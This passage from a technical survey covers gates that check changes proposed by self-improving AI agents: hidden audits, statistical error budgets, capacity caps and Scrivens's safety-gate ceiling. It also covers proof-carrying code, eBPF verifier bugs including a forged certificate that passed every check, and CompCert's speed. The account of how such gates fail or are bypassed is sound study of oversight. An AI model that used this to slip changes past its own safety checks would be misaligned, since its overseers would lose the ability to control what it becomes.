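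*Self-Authored Verification* then adds a hidden audit. The system plays games with the old and new programs, keeps the old one if the new one is clearly worse, and tells the agent only whether it accepted the change. On the game Breakout, with equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate based on the agent's own tests and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Most of the benefit in this trial therefore came from being able to keep the old version at all. In a larger set of runs that did not equalise the number of proposals, four of five models scored at least twice as high with the hidden audit as with the gate based on their own tests.

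The audit can also be wrong. In one run it accepted a program whose score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 on the hidden games but fell from 17.6 to 13.8 under real conditions. The gate then rejected the next 19 candidates and kept the worse program.

Asking a model to judge its own work is no substitute for an outside test. In Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct answer on only 41.9%. Using a stronger model as judge raised that figure by 3.5 points, and using a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) ranks coding agents by having a model compare them in pairs. When Ren and colleagues tried a similar method within ELITE, the agent reached 85% on SWE-bench Pro but fell to 46% on Polyglot, again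 in a single run.

### An error budget for the whole run

Even a good outside test can approve a useless change by luck, and over many rounds this becomes likely. A gate with a 5% chance of accepting each useless change has an 87% chance of accepting at least one out of 40 such changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that limits this risk over the whole run.

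Their gate lets the proposer use any data and screen as many candidates as it likes, but the proposer must then freeze one. The gate compares that candidate with the current version on freshly drawn test cases, so a lucky score during the search does not count towards acceptance.

The run also has an error budget δ, which limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. One way to divide it is to allow the *k*-th confirmation an error probability of

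α<sub>*k*</sub> = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first confirmation gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so all but the first and last terms of the sum cancel. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it also stays within δ. A confirmation uses up its share even if it ends in rejection.

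The gate can decide on a candidate by placing imaginary bets. It starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction, say a fifth, on the candidate in each test. The money is multiplied by 1.2 if only the candidate succeeds and by 0.8 if only the current version succeeds. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the gate accepts the candidate when the money reaches that target. At α = 5% the target is 20 units, which takes at least 17 wins. By the tenth confirmation the target is 2,200 units, which takes at least 43 wins.

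Wu and colleagues tested such a gate on a program that adjusts a numerical integration routine. They ran the program 2,000 times for 40 rounds each and counted how many of 36 integrals the final routine solved accurately enough.

| Gate | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Integrals solved at the end | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen of eight tests | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
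| Screen, then confirmation within a 5% budget for the run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation removed the wrong acceptances but needed about nine times as many tests and gained less than two percentage points. The budget for the whole run had no visible advantage over a fixed 5% limit. With a stricter accuracy requirement, the quick screen made no mistakes and reached the same result as the other gates, with less than a third as many tests as the budgeted gate.

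The budget can also make the gate miss many improvements. In simulations where each useful change brought only a small gain, proposers offered about 18 useful changes per run. The gate with a fixed 5% limit accepted 1.30 of them on average and the budgeted gate only 0.32, so the budget cut progress by about three-quarters. It also cut the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from about 4% to 0.15%, but nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. When the best changes brought larger gains, the budget reduced progress by only about 6%.

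A better test would recover only part of this loss. By the tenth confirmation, the gate in the simulations detected a gain of 0.10 (on a scale where individual results are −1 or +1) 4.6% of the time. With the same limit of 512 observations, even the best possible test would detect it only 14.6% of the time.

Confirmation takes a much smaller share of the computing when the proposals take a lot of it. Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier, where three candidates took over an hour to train and confirming one took about half a minute. The gate accepted the first candidate, which improved accuracy by 12 percentage points. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points during the search but nothing in confirmation. On a separate set of images, the second candidate's advantage was only 0.04 points, so rejecting it lost little accuracy.

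The shrinking error allowance may eventually stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each confirmation can only be so strong, the gate will accept only a finite number of changes, however many good ones the proposer finds. Their bound on that number is far too large to predict when progress would stop, and a gate that gathers more evidence as the run continues may avoid the limit.

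### A limit on capacity

A system can also improve on its tests while losing the ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sorts numbers into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. The learner can raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, even random ones. If the degree keeps rising but the amount of data does not, a perfect fit no longer indicates that the learner will do well on new numbers.

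Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. A self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from any source of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could reach. Capacity means roughly the number of examples that a family of models can fit however those examples are labeled. Their agent makes only changes that it can prove will raise its utility immediately, so proof gates can fail in this way too. The utility may measure performance on a finite set of data, and a proof that it will rise does not show that the agent will do better on other data.

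Their remedy is a gate that accepts a change only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by at least a set margin and the new model's capacity stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Under their assumptions, every accepted change then reduces the true error with high probability. But the cap will also reject some larger models that would have done better. This loss could be considerable, because the guarantee covers even the worst possible source of data, while large neural networks often predict well on real data despite having enough capacity to memorise their training examples.

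### Scrivens's ceiling

Scrivens argues that safety gates should use verification because classifiers, which judge changes by their measurable features, cannot remain both safe and useful over a long run. Let δ<sub>*n*</sub> be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step *n*, and *s*<sub>*n*</sub> the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires that

Σ δ<sub>*n*</sub> < ∞ and Σ *s*<sub>*n*</sub> = ∞

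Total risk must stay bounded, while total benefit, counted in accepted safe changes, must grow without limit. Scrivens proves that a classifier cannot meet both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap in their features and δ<sub>*n*</sub> falls like 1/*n*<sup>*p*</sup> with *p* > 1. The theorem does not cover some schedules in which δ<sub>*n*</sub> falls more slowly, so Scrivens also derives a ceiling for runs of any finite length.

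Suppose the gate gives each change a score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres is Δ standard deviations. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the gate sets its threshold to accept a share δ of unsafe changes, it accepts a share Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(δ) + Δ) of safe ones, and no other rule based on the same features does better. With a total risk budget *B* over *N* steps, the best plan spends *B*/*N* at each step, which gives

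*U*\* = *N* · Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

For *N* = 10<sup>6</sup>, *B* = 1 and Δ = 1, the share of unsafe changes accepted is 10<sup>−6</sup>, and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(10<sup>−6</sup>) is about −4.753. Adding 1 gives −3.753, and Φ(−3.753) is about 0.0000872. The classifier therefore accepts at most about 87 safe changes in a million steps, while Scrivens says a verifier accepts about 500,000.

Real classifiers may do much worse than this. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robots. These values lower the ceiling to between 1.3 and 1.6 accepted changes. The ceiling for a gate that ignored the features and accepted changes at random would be 1, so these features contained almost no information about safety.

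The ceiling applies when the amount of evidence about each change is fixed, but a test gate can collect more. If one test separates safe from unsafe changes by Δ, the average of *k* independent tests of the same kind separates them by Δ√*k*. Accepting half of the safe changes in the example requires a separation of 4.753, which takes 23 tests per change if Δ = 1, or about 2,700 if Δ = 0.091. Lengthening the run from 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> steps raises the 23 tests to 50. A moderate number of tests per change can therefore be enough even for a long run, provided that the tests are independent and that unsafe behaviour shows up in them.

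Scrivens's own experiments suggest the same conclusion. Of three methods that could fully simulate each candidate, two accepted no unsafe changes in 200 steps, while accepting 37 and 78 safe ones. Scrivens's verifier accepted no changes when the proposals were the same size.

### How the verifier gets to 500,000

Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller known to be safe, such as one that steers a robot past obstacles with a distance *m* to spare. It also needs a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the controller's parameters. Any change smaller than *m*/*L* is therefore safe, so the verifier accepts those changes and rejects the rest. Each check takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

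The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of one million proposals, a rate Scrivens reached by making the proposals smaller. For a controller with 240 parameters, the typical change per parameter was 0.00033, while the classifiers were given changes about 30 times larger, at 0.01. At 0.01, the verifier accepts fewer than one proposal in a million, which is no better than the classifiers.

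The number of accepted changes is therefore a poor measure of progress. It takes 30 small steps in the same direction to cover the distance of one large step, and about 900 if their directions are random. The count also includes every safe change, whether or not it improves anything.

The ball also limits progress. When Scrivens searched for improvements inside one ball, performance rose by about 3% and the search used 95% of the radius. Improving further requires moving the centre of the ball to a new controller and checking that controller by simulation on a fixed list of scenarios, so the verifier also depends on tests. Scrivens did this repeatedly and gained about 10% in total. In a typical run, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius shrank to a seventh of its original size, leaving less and less room for further changes. On a simulated robot arm, the margin grew instead.

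The guarantee also depends on *L*. Scrivens proved values of *L* for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but these cautious values make the ball very small. For the largest controller, the proven *L* gives a radius of 0.00003, while an estimated *L* gives 0.0238, nearly 800 times as much. The runs that moved the ball used estimates, which can let unsafe changes through. When Scrivens added obstacles around the robot arm, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes out of 400.

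For language models, all the reported acceptance rates depend on estimated constants. In the GPT-2 trial, "safe" meant only that a measure of the model's prediction error stayed below twice its starting value. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the verifier accepted 79% of 200 training steps, and a ten-prompt safety test found no problems. On a stricter 50-prompt test, 20 of the 49 models Scrivens checked outside the ball failed, and so did the final model. Scrivens also derived a formula for *L* that doesn't require estimating it from trial changes, but for a model of this size the resulting ball has room for only about two training steps.

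## Proof-carrying code and the programs an operating system will accept

Scrivens's verifier rejects every large change, even a safe one. A gate can accept more changes if each comes with a proof that it is safe. Two researchers tried this in 1996 with code that runs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which can access all of a computer's memory. Users want to run their own code there because it runs faster, but one bad instruction can crash the machine or expose its data.

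### How proof-carrying code works

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) describe a method they call proof-carrying code. The host, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy that sets out the conditions guaranteed to hold when a program starts, a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula, and the rules of inference that a proof may use. If a program's formula is true, the program never breaks the policy.

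The supplier works out the formula for its program, proves it, and sends the proof along with the machine code. The host recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

Suppose the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two words, a tag and a value. A user's code may read both words of its own entry but may change the value only if the tag is not 0. A program that adds 1 to the value reads both words, jumps to the end if the tag is 0, and otherwise writes the new value. Its formula requires that both words be readable and that the value be writable if the tag is not 0. The policy allows exactly this, so the proof is short, and Necula and Lee's checker took 1.4 milliseconds to validate it.

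If an attacker removed the jump, the formula would require the value to be writable regardless of the tag, and the old proof would no longer match. An attacker can tamper with the code or the proof undetected only if the result still obeys the policy. The checker is only about five pages of C.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network packets an application receives. Operating systems then usually ran these filters in an interpreter, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which checked every memory access as the filter ran. Necula and Lee instead wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, which guarantees that it finishes.

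| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A simple theorem prover found them in 5 to 10 seconds, although at first the researchers sometimes had to give it facts about arithmetic.

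On a recording of 200,000 packets, the interpreted filters were about 10 times slower than the proved ones. The proved filters also ran about 25% faster than sandboxed versions, which contain an extra check at each memory access. The proved TCP filter's speed made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with the sandbox. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, those packets would arrive in about 1 second and 28 seconds, respectively.

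Much of the tenfold gain comes from running machine code instead of interpreting, and a compiler could have provided some of it without proofs. The sandboxed filters are a fairer comparison because they used the same assembly code with checks added. Their policy was also looser, since it let them read a whole 2,048-byte block however short the packet was.

The proof also made it safe to accept code that a cautious kernel developer might have refused. Necula and Lee wrote a 39-instruction routine to compute checksums for packet headers, using tricks that would be hard to review by eye. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

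### Why proofs grew and types spread

The checksum routine contains a loop, and loops make proofs much harder to find. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write it themselves. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

Branches cause a different problem, because the formula covers both outcomes of each branch and each outcome includes the rest of the program. With 20 branches in a row, the code after the last one can appear in the formula 2<sup>20</sup> times, or about a million. Stating invariants at points along the way prevents this, because each stretch of code then needs only one short proof. None of the 1996 examples had this problem, but Necula and Lee warned that proofs could grow exponentially with the size of the program.

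Later researchers made the certificates smaller. In *Certificate Size Reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code*, Albert, Arenas and colleagues (2010) used an analyser that goes over a program repeatedly until its conclusions stop changing. The host needs only a single pass to confirm that the final conclusions no longer change. The supplier sends those conclusions but can leave out any that the host can work out during that pass.

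For example, a routine may return 1.0 in one case and 1 in another. If the analyser looks at the 1.0 case first, it concludes that the result is a real number, and the second case doesn't change that, so the certificate can be empty. In the opposite order, the analyser first concludes that the result is an integer and has to start again, so the certificate must state that the result is a real number. In tests, this method made certificates 3.35 times smaller without increasing checking time.

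The most widely adopted form carries even less. A Java compiler translates a program into bytecode, instructions for a virtual machine, and the host checks the bytecode's types before running it. Since Java 6, released in 2006, compiled files have included the types expected at jump targets, so the host can check the bytecode in one pass. WebAssembly, which web browsers use to run compiled programs, also relies on a type check. Suppliers need no theorem prover, because an ordinary compiler already tracks the types.

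But types can express fewer rules than proofs can. Necula and Lee pointed out that Java's bytecode types cannot express the rule that a program stays within the bounds of an array, so the virtual machine has to check this while the program runs. The types also cannot express a rule like the one about the tag and the value. Type checking therefore avoids the work of proving, but the program runs somewhat more slowly and the guarantee is narrower.

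### How the eBPF verifier decides

Linux now has a much larger gate of this kind. Its eBPF system, a descendant of the packet filter that Necula and Lee outperformed, lets users add programs to the running kernel for networking, monitoring and security. These programs come as bytecode with no proof attached, so a part of the kernel called the verifier must establish their safety itself. The advantage, as Fink (2026) explains in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, is that nobody has to trust the compiler. But the verifier must rediscover facts that the compiler may already have established.

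The verifier follows the possible paths through the program without running it. For each register, it records the range of possible values and which bits are known. At every memory access, it checks that the whole range stays within bounds. When it reaches a state already covered by one it has found safe, it skips the rest of that path. If every path passes, the kernel translates the bytecode into machine code and runs it.

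Because the verifier mostly tracks each register separately, it loses relationships between them. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *x* bytes, where *x* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *x* and takes up at most the remaining 800 − *x* bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier records only that the second record's start and length each lie between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives an end as late as byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects a safe program.

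*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) reports that programmers adjust their C code or switch off compiler optimisations until the resulting bytecode passes the verifier. These fixes are fragile because a new compiler version may produce different bytecode from the same source.

The verifier's error messages are little help because they show where it stopped, which may be far from the cause. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reports that an AI model repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs in one attempt, and 38 when it was also told where the verifier had lost the necessary information. Much of the difficulty a gate creates for a proposer can therefore depend on how informative its error messages are.

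Programs that the verifier accepts also lose speed. In *Safely Optimizing eBPF for Hardware and Workloads*, Zheng and Sun (2026) found that eBPF code ran 1.7 to 2.1 times slower than the same code compiled directly for the processor, across 27 small benchmarks. The bytecode suits verification better than execution, and kernel developers keep the translator simple because a bug in it would make verified code unsafe. Zheng and Sun propose letting the kernel run native code while the verifier checks an eBPF program that simulates it. Applications ran up to 1.83 times faster this way, so much of the slowdown comes from how Linux implements verification rather than from safety checking itself.

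### Users pressing on the gate

Until 2019, an eBPF program could have at most 4,096 instructions, and users worked around this by splitting their work into chains of smaller programs. Linux 5.2 removed that limit for privileged users, and the remaining limit applies to the verifier's work. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most 1 million instructions per program, while programs from unprivileged users must still fit into 4,096.

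Loops were a harder case. The verifier used to reject every program that contained one. This guaranteed that programs would finish, but Corbet (2018) noted in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* that it also ruled out many useful ones. Programmers worked around the restriction by telling the compiler to unroll their loops, which means copying the body once for each pass. Starovoitov (2019) started from this workaround in *bpf: introduce bounded loops*, which proposed accepting loops. Since programs already contained the unrolled copies, the verifier could just as well simulate every pass itself. Linux 5.3 included the change later that year.

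But a loop with many passes can still use up the million instructions. In 2022, Linux 5.17 added a built-in function that runs a loop on the program's behalf. *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* (ebpfchirp) explains that the function allows about 8 million passes, and that the verifier examines the loop body only once because the function itself guarantees that the loop ends. Programmers still have to rewrite ordinary C loops to use the function. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026), presented at a developers' meeting, describes work on accepting ordinary loops without simulating every pass.

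These changes made the verifier better at recognising safe programs and kept the requirement that programs be safe. Other changes bypassed the verifier. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) describes a trend of adding built-in kernel functions that do things the verifier would not allow. An eBPF program can call these functions, but the verifier does not examine their code, so the safety guarantee does not cover what they do.

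Some researchers would rather replace the verifier. In *Rex*, programmers write kernel extensions in the safe part of Rust. The Rust compiler checks memory safety, and a small runtime handles properties that are hard to check in advance, such as whether the program finishes. The rules are easier to predict because they are those of a language programmers know. But the kernel's safety then depends on the Rust compiler and the runtime, neither of which the present design has to trust.

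### Bugs in a growing checker

Each extension of the verifier can also introduce errors. In 2019, a reviewer of Starovoitov's patches warned that the verifier had become so complex that it was "very easy to miss issues". By 2021 it had about 10,000 lines of code, according to Nelson and colleagues, and public vulnerability records listed 10 security flaws in it for that year.

They describe an earlier flaw, from 2018. A program stores 2<sup>32</sup> in a 64-bit register and then shifts the register's lower 32 bits right by 31 places. Those bits are all 0, so the processor's result is 0. The verifier wrongly shifted the full number before dropping the upper bits, so its result was 2. The program next subtracts 2 and uses the result as a position in an array. The verifier calculated position 0, but the processor writes to position −2, outside the array. With the right choice of numbers, an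 attacker could use this to reach memory that the program must not touch.

Formal methods have covered parts of the verifier. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) spent four years checking how it tracks values, and found some operations whose errors a later step corrects. Kernel developers now run Agni, a tool from this line of work, in their routine testing. But *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody has formally examined the whole verifier, which changes considerably with every kernel release. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, found that frequent updates keep introducing bugs that let unsafe programs through.

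Most Linux distributions now allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs, because their maintainers fear that the verifier might accept an unsafe one. For everyone else, the effect is the same as if the verifier rejected every program.

### Proofs return to the kernel

Attaching proofs to programs would let the kernel accept more of them without making its verifier increasingly complex. Nelson and colleagues tried this in 2021 with ExoBPF, which uses Lean for both the safety specification and the proofs. They wrote a verifier in Lean and proved once that every program it accepts is safe. Each program's proof then only has to show that the Lean verifier accepts it.

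For one example program, the general proof was 28 MB and took 7.5 seconds to check. The program-specific part was only 8 kB but still took 1.3 seconds, several hundred times as long as the packet filters of 1996 took. Storing the result of the general check would avoid repeating the 7.5-second step. ExoBPF remained a prototype, and Cai and colleagues report that the project ended after the proofs turned out to be very large.

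The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a more modest design that appeared at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles in 2025, keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only when the verifier would otherwise reject a program. As Sun (2025) describes in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, the kernel traces back through the instructions that led to the problem and writes a formula that could be true only if something went wrong. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula can never be true. If it succeeds, the kernel checks the proof and continues its analysis with the new information.

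In the buffer example, the formula requires *x* to be between 0 and 800 and *x* + (800 − *x*) to be greater than 800. No number satisfies both conditions. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and even the largest took less than about three seconds to check. The 512 programs come from a collection of 1,588 compiled files, many of which share source code. Sun told Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, that the 512 were those the verifier analysed in different ways. Since the collection contains only rejected programs, it can't be used to estimate what share of all safe programs the verifier rejects. It also leaves out programs that developers rewrote or gave up on.

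BCF moves the search for proofs out of the kernel, but it adds a checker of about 5,000 lines that has to be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this checker when they began to formalise it in 2026. For one kind of proof step, the checker accepted any equation without checking it, and in tests on real programs 7.2% of all steps were unchecked.

Another bug was in a rule for comparing products that holds for ordinary integers but not for integers stored in a fixed number of bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so the computer treats the result as less than 0 × 2. The rule ignored this, so it could produce a false statement, from which any other statement can be derived. Cai and colleagues used the rule to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for every formula. An attacker could have used such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a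 check.

Their replacement, Keel, accepts the same certificates but comes with machine-checked proofs about the checker itself. Cai and colleagues first wrote a checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula can never be true. They then wrote a version in a small subset of C and proved that it agrees with the first, handles memory correctly, and uses time and memory at most proportional to the size of its input. Without that limit on time and memory, an attacker could stall the kernel with a certificate designed to be slow to check.

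Keel recovers the same number of the 1,588 files as BCF's checker. With either one, the kernel loads 1,226 (77%) and rejects the other 362, so closing the security holes did not reduce the number of programs accepted. In a separate test on stand-alone certificates, Keel accepted 16 valid ones that the older checker rejected, and it rejected the forged ones.

Keel is no slower than the old checker either. About 98.6% of certificates take 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker. The larger ones take a median of 55 microseconds with Keel and 110 with the old checker, mainly because Keel stores terms in a better way, which an unverified checker could also do. Keel's memory use peaks at 13 KB for a typical certificate, compared with 10 KB for the old checker. The counters that enforce its limits on time and memory slow the largest checks by about 2%.

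The proofs, which AI tools helped to write, took the most work. Proving that the C version matches the Lean version took 52,398 lines, and proving the limits on time and memory took another 12,863. Later additions take much less work because the rules sit in a table separate from the checking code. Cai and colleagues added 13 rules with 633 lines of Lean and no change to the C functions.

Keel verifies only the proof checker. The old verifier still decides which formula needs a proof, and if it gets the formula wrong, a correct proof offers no protection. Users must also trust the C compiler and the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls.

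Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich wants to go further by returning to something close to the 1996 design. A tool outside the kernel would supply the invariants for a whole program, including its loops, and a small checker would confirm them without exploring each pass through a loop. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, describes a related system in which programmers write annotations to help the prover. The Munich prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far. Its designers regard the safety policy as a central problem, because it has to cover every kernel function that a program may call and be updated as those functions change.

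## How fast verified compilers and libraries run

The eBPF verifier checks only that a program does no damage, so a program that computes the wrong answer can still pass. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, has to meet a stricter requirement, because the translated program must behave as the original specifies. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began developing in France around 2005, comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets this requirement. Ordinary compilers have no such proof, so timing the same programs compiled both ways gives some of the clearest evidence of how much verification reduces speed.

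### What CompCert proves

The theorem stated in CompCert's manual is that if CompCert translates a source program *S* into assembly code *C* without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of *C* improves on one of the behaviours allowed for *S*. Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether and how it ends. It does not include running time or memory use, so very slow code could satisfy the theorem.

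The word "improves" is there for programs with errors. If *S* divides by zero but never uses the result, CompCert may drop the division, and *C* then runs normally. For a source program that has no such errors, Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gives a simpler property:

For every behaviour *B*, if *C* can show *B*, then *S* can show *B*.

The implication runs from *C* to *S* because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression. The theorem, like the soundness of any gate, would also hold if the compiler rejected every program, so the developers still need tests to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people write.

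CompCert compiles C to assembly in 15 passes, using eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof. The developers define when a state of the pass's input program matches a state of its output program, then prove that matching states stay matched as both programs run.

For example, one pass avoids repeated calculations. Suppose the old program computes *r* = *a* + *b* when the register *x* already holds that sum. The new program copies *x* into *r*. Two states match here if their registers and memory are equal and *x* = *a* + *b*. After one step, the old program has *a* + *b* in *r* and the new one has *x* in *r*, so the states still match. A similar argument for every kind of instruction covers a run of any length. Linking the 15 proofs gives the theorem for the whole chain.

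The manual also quotes testers who fed random programs to CompCert for about six years of processor time. The early 2011 version was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong translations.

### The gap with ordinary compilers

The usual comparison is with GCC, a widely used free compiler with several optimisation levels, from -O0 (none) through -O1 to -O2 and above. In 2009 Leroy timed 17 small programs on a PowerPC processor. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's at -O0, 7% slower than GCC's at -O1 and 12% slower than GCC's at -O2. Results varied widely between programs, and compared with -O2, an encryption program took 54% longer while a virtual machine took 30% less time.

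The gap with -O1 has hardly changed, since the current manual puts it at about 10%. The gap with -O2 is often much wider than in 2009. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, compared a recent CompCert with GCC 15.2 on an AMD desktop processor:

| Program | Extra running time with CompCert, compared with GCC -O2 |
|---|---|
| SQLite (database) | 1% |
| 29 small programs (average) | 26% |
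| Zstd (compression) | 39% |
| NAB (molecular modelling) | 52% |
| LBM (fluid simulation) | 54% |
| TeaLeaf (heat conduction) | 59% |
| Neutron (particle transport) | 119% |

The figures for all but the small programs come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the range is too wide to be noise. CompCert barely slows a database but more than doubles the running time of a physics simulation. This is probably because CompCert does not optimise loops, which, according to the manual, makes it do worse on programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic.

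Some comparisons also leave out a small slowdown. Many processors can multiply and add in a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice and so gives a slightly different answer. The C standard allows compilers to substitute this instruction for a separate multiply and add, but CompCert's theorem does not. To keep his comparison fair, Leroy let CompCert use the instruction anyway, while Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, switched it off in GCC. Numerical programs may therefore lose a little more speed in ordinary use than these comparisons show.

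CompCert's main customers, makers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems, often turn compiler optimisation off because they have to show that the machine code matches the source. GCC -O2 is therefore the wrong baseline for them. A verified compiler can make their programs faster, since its proof provides part of the evidence they need. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen, which calculated in 2018 that CompCert reduced its worst-case processor load by about 28% compared with a conventional compiler. AbsInt sells CompCert, and the quotation does not give the other compiler's settings, but Leroy's measurements also show CompCert's output running faster than unoptimised code.

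### Hard proofs or too little labour

Monniaux and Six looked for the causes of the gap in small programs with tight loops, and found that CompCert lacks several standard optimisations. One replaces a multiplication inside a loop with an addition. If a loop needs *i* × *N* for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the program can keep a running total and add *N* on each pass. Another converts a 32-bit loop counter to 64 bits once, before the loop starts, instead of on every pass. A third, software pipelining, starts work for the next pass before the current one has finished.

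Leroy's explanation in 2009 was mostly that the CompCert team wanted a complete proved chain from source to assembly, so it worked first on the passes that no compiler can do without. Proofs also make each optimisation more work to add. Inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of its body, takes about 560 lines of code in CompCert and 2,100 lines of proof.

Changes to a program's memory layout are particularly awkward to verify. Monniaux (2023), in *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler*, gives the example of a function whose last action is to call itself. A compiler can replace that call with a jump back to the start of the function. The change is trivial to program, but the proof has to relate two different memory layouts throughout the run, because the old version sets up a new block of memory for each call and the new version reuses one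 block. Monniaux completed the proof and added the optimisation to a research version of CompCert.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a similar case in the control systems of nuclear power plants, where the software spends much of its time copying small data structures. CompCert treated each copy as a single unit that its optimisations could not change, and unproved code turned these units into machine instructions at the end. Berard and Kreckel added passes that merge neighbouring copies and move more bytes at a time. In a test with the specification of a real safety system, functions that copy input signals ran 1.64 times faster on average across 82 processors, and 1.90 times faster when the variables were also put in a better order. The new passes also made the compiler more trustworthy by replacing most of the unproved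 code. Framatome, which makes the control system, has not yet added them to its product.

These cases suggest that the optimisations are missing mainly because their proofs are hard and so take a lot of work. Wang and colleagues report that AI agents recently added loop unrolling and instruction scheduling, with proofs, to a version of CompCert in Lean. However, more work on proofs would not let CompCert use the combined multiply-and-add instruction, because that instruction changes the program's results. CompCert's developers would have to loosen the theorem to allow it.

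### Checking each result instead of proving the optimiser

A compiler can also use an optimiser that nobody has proved correct. After each run, a separate program called a validator compares the code before and after. If it can establish that the two behave the same, the compiler uses the new code, and otherwise it keeps the old. This method is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998. Leroy shows that it gives the same guarantee as a proved optimiser if the validator itself has a proof of this property:

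If Validate(*S*, *C*) = true, then *C* preserves the behaviour of *S*.

The optimiser and validator work like the proposer and proof gate of a self-improving system. If the validator fails to validate an optimisation, the only consequence is that the program runs slower than it could have.

Monniaux and Six use this method to copy the first pass of a loop and place the copy in front of the loop. Their optimiser also supplies a table *f*, which gives the original of each instruction in the new code. For every new instruction *p*, the validator checks two things:

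- *p* and *f*(*p*) perform the same operation.
- Wherever *p* can lead to an instruction *s*, *f*(*p*) leads to *f*(*s*) in the same way.

If both hold everywhere, the two programs perform the same operations in the same order. The proof doesn't depend on why the optimiser chose to copy a particular loop, so developers can change how it chooses loops without changing the proof.

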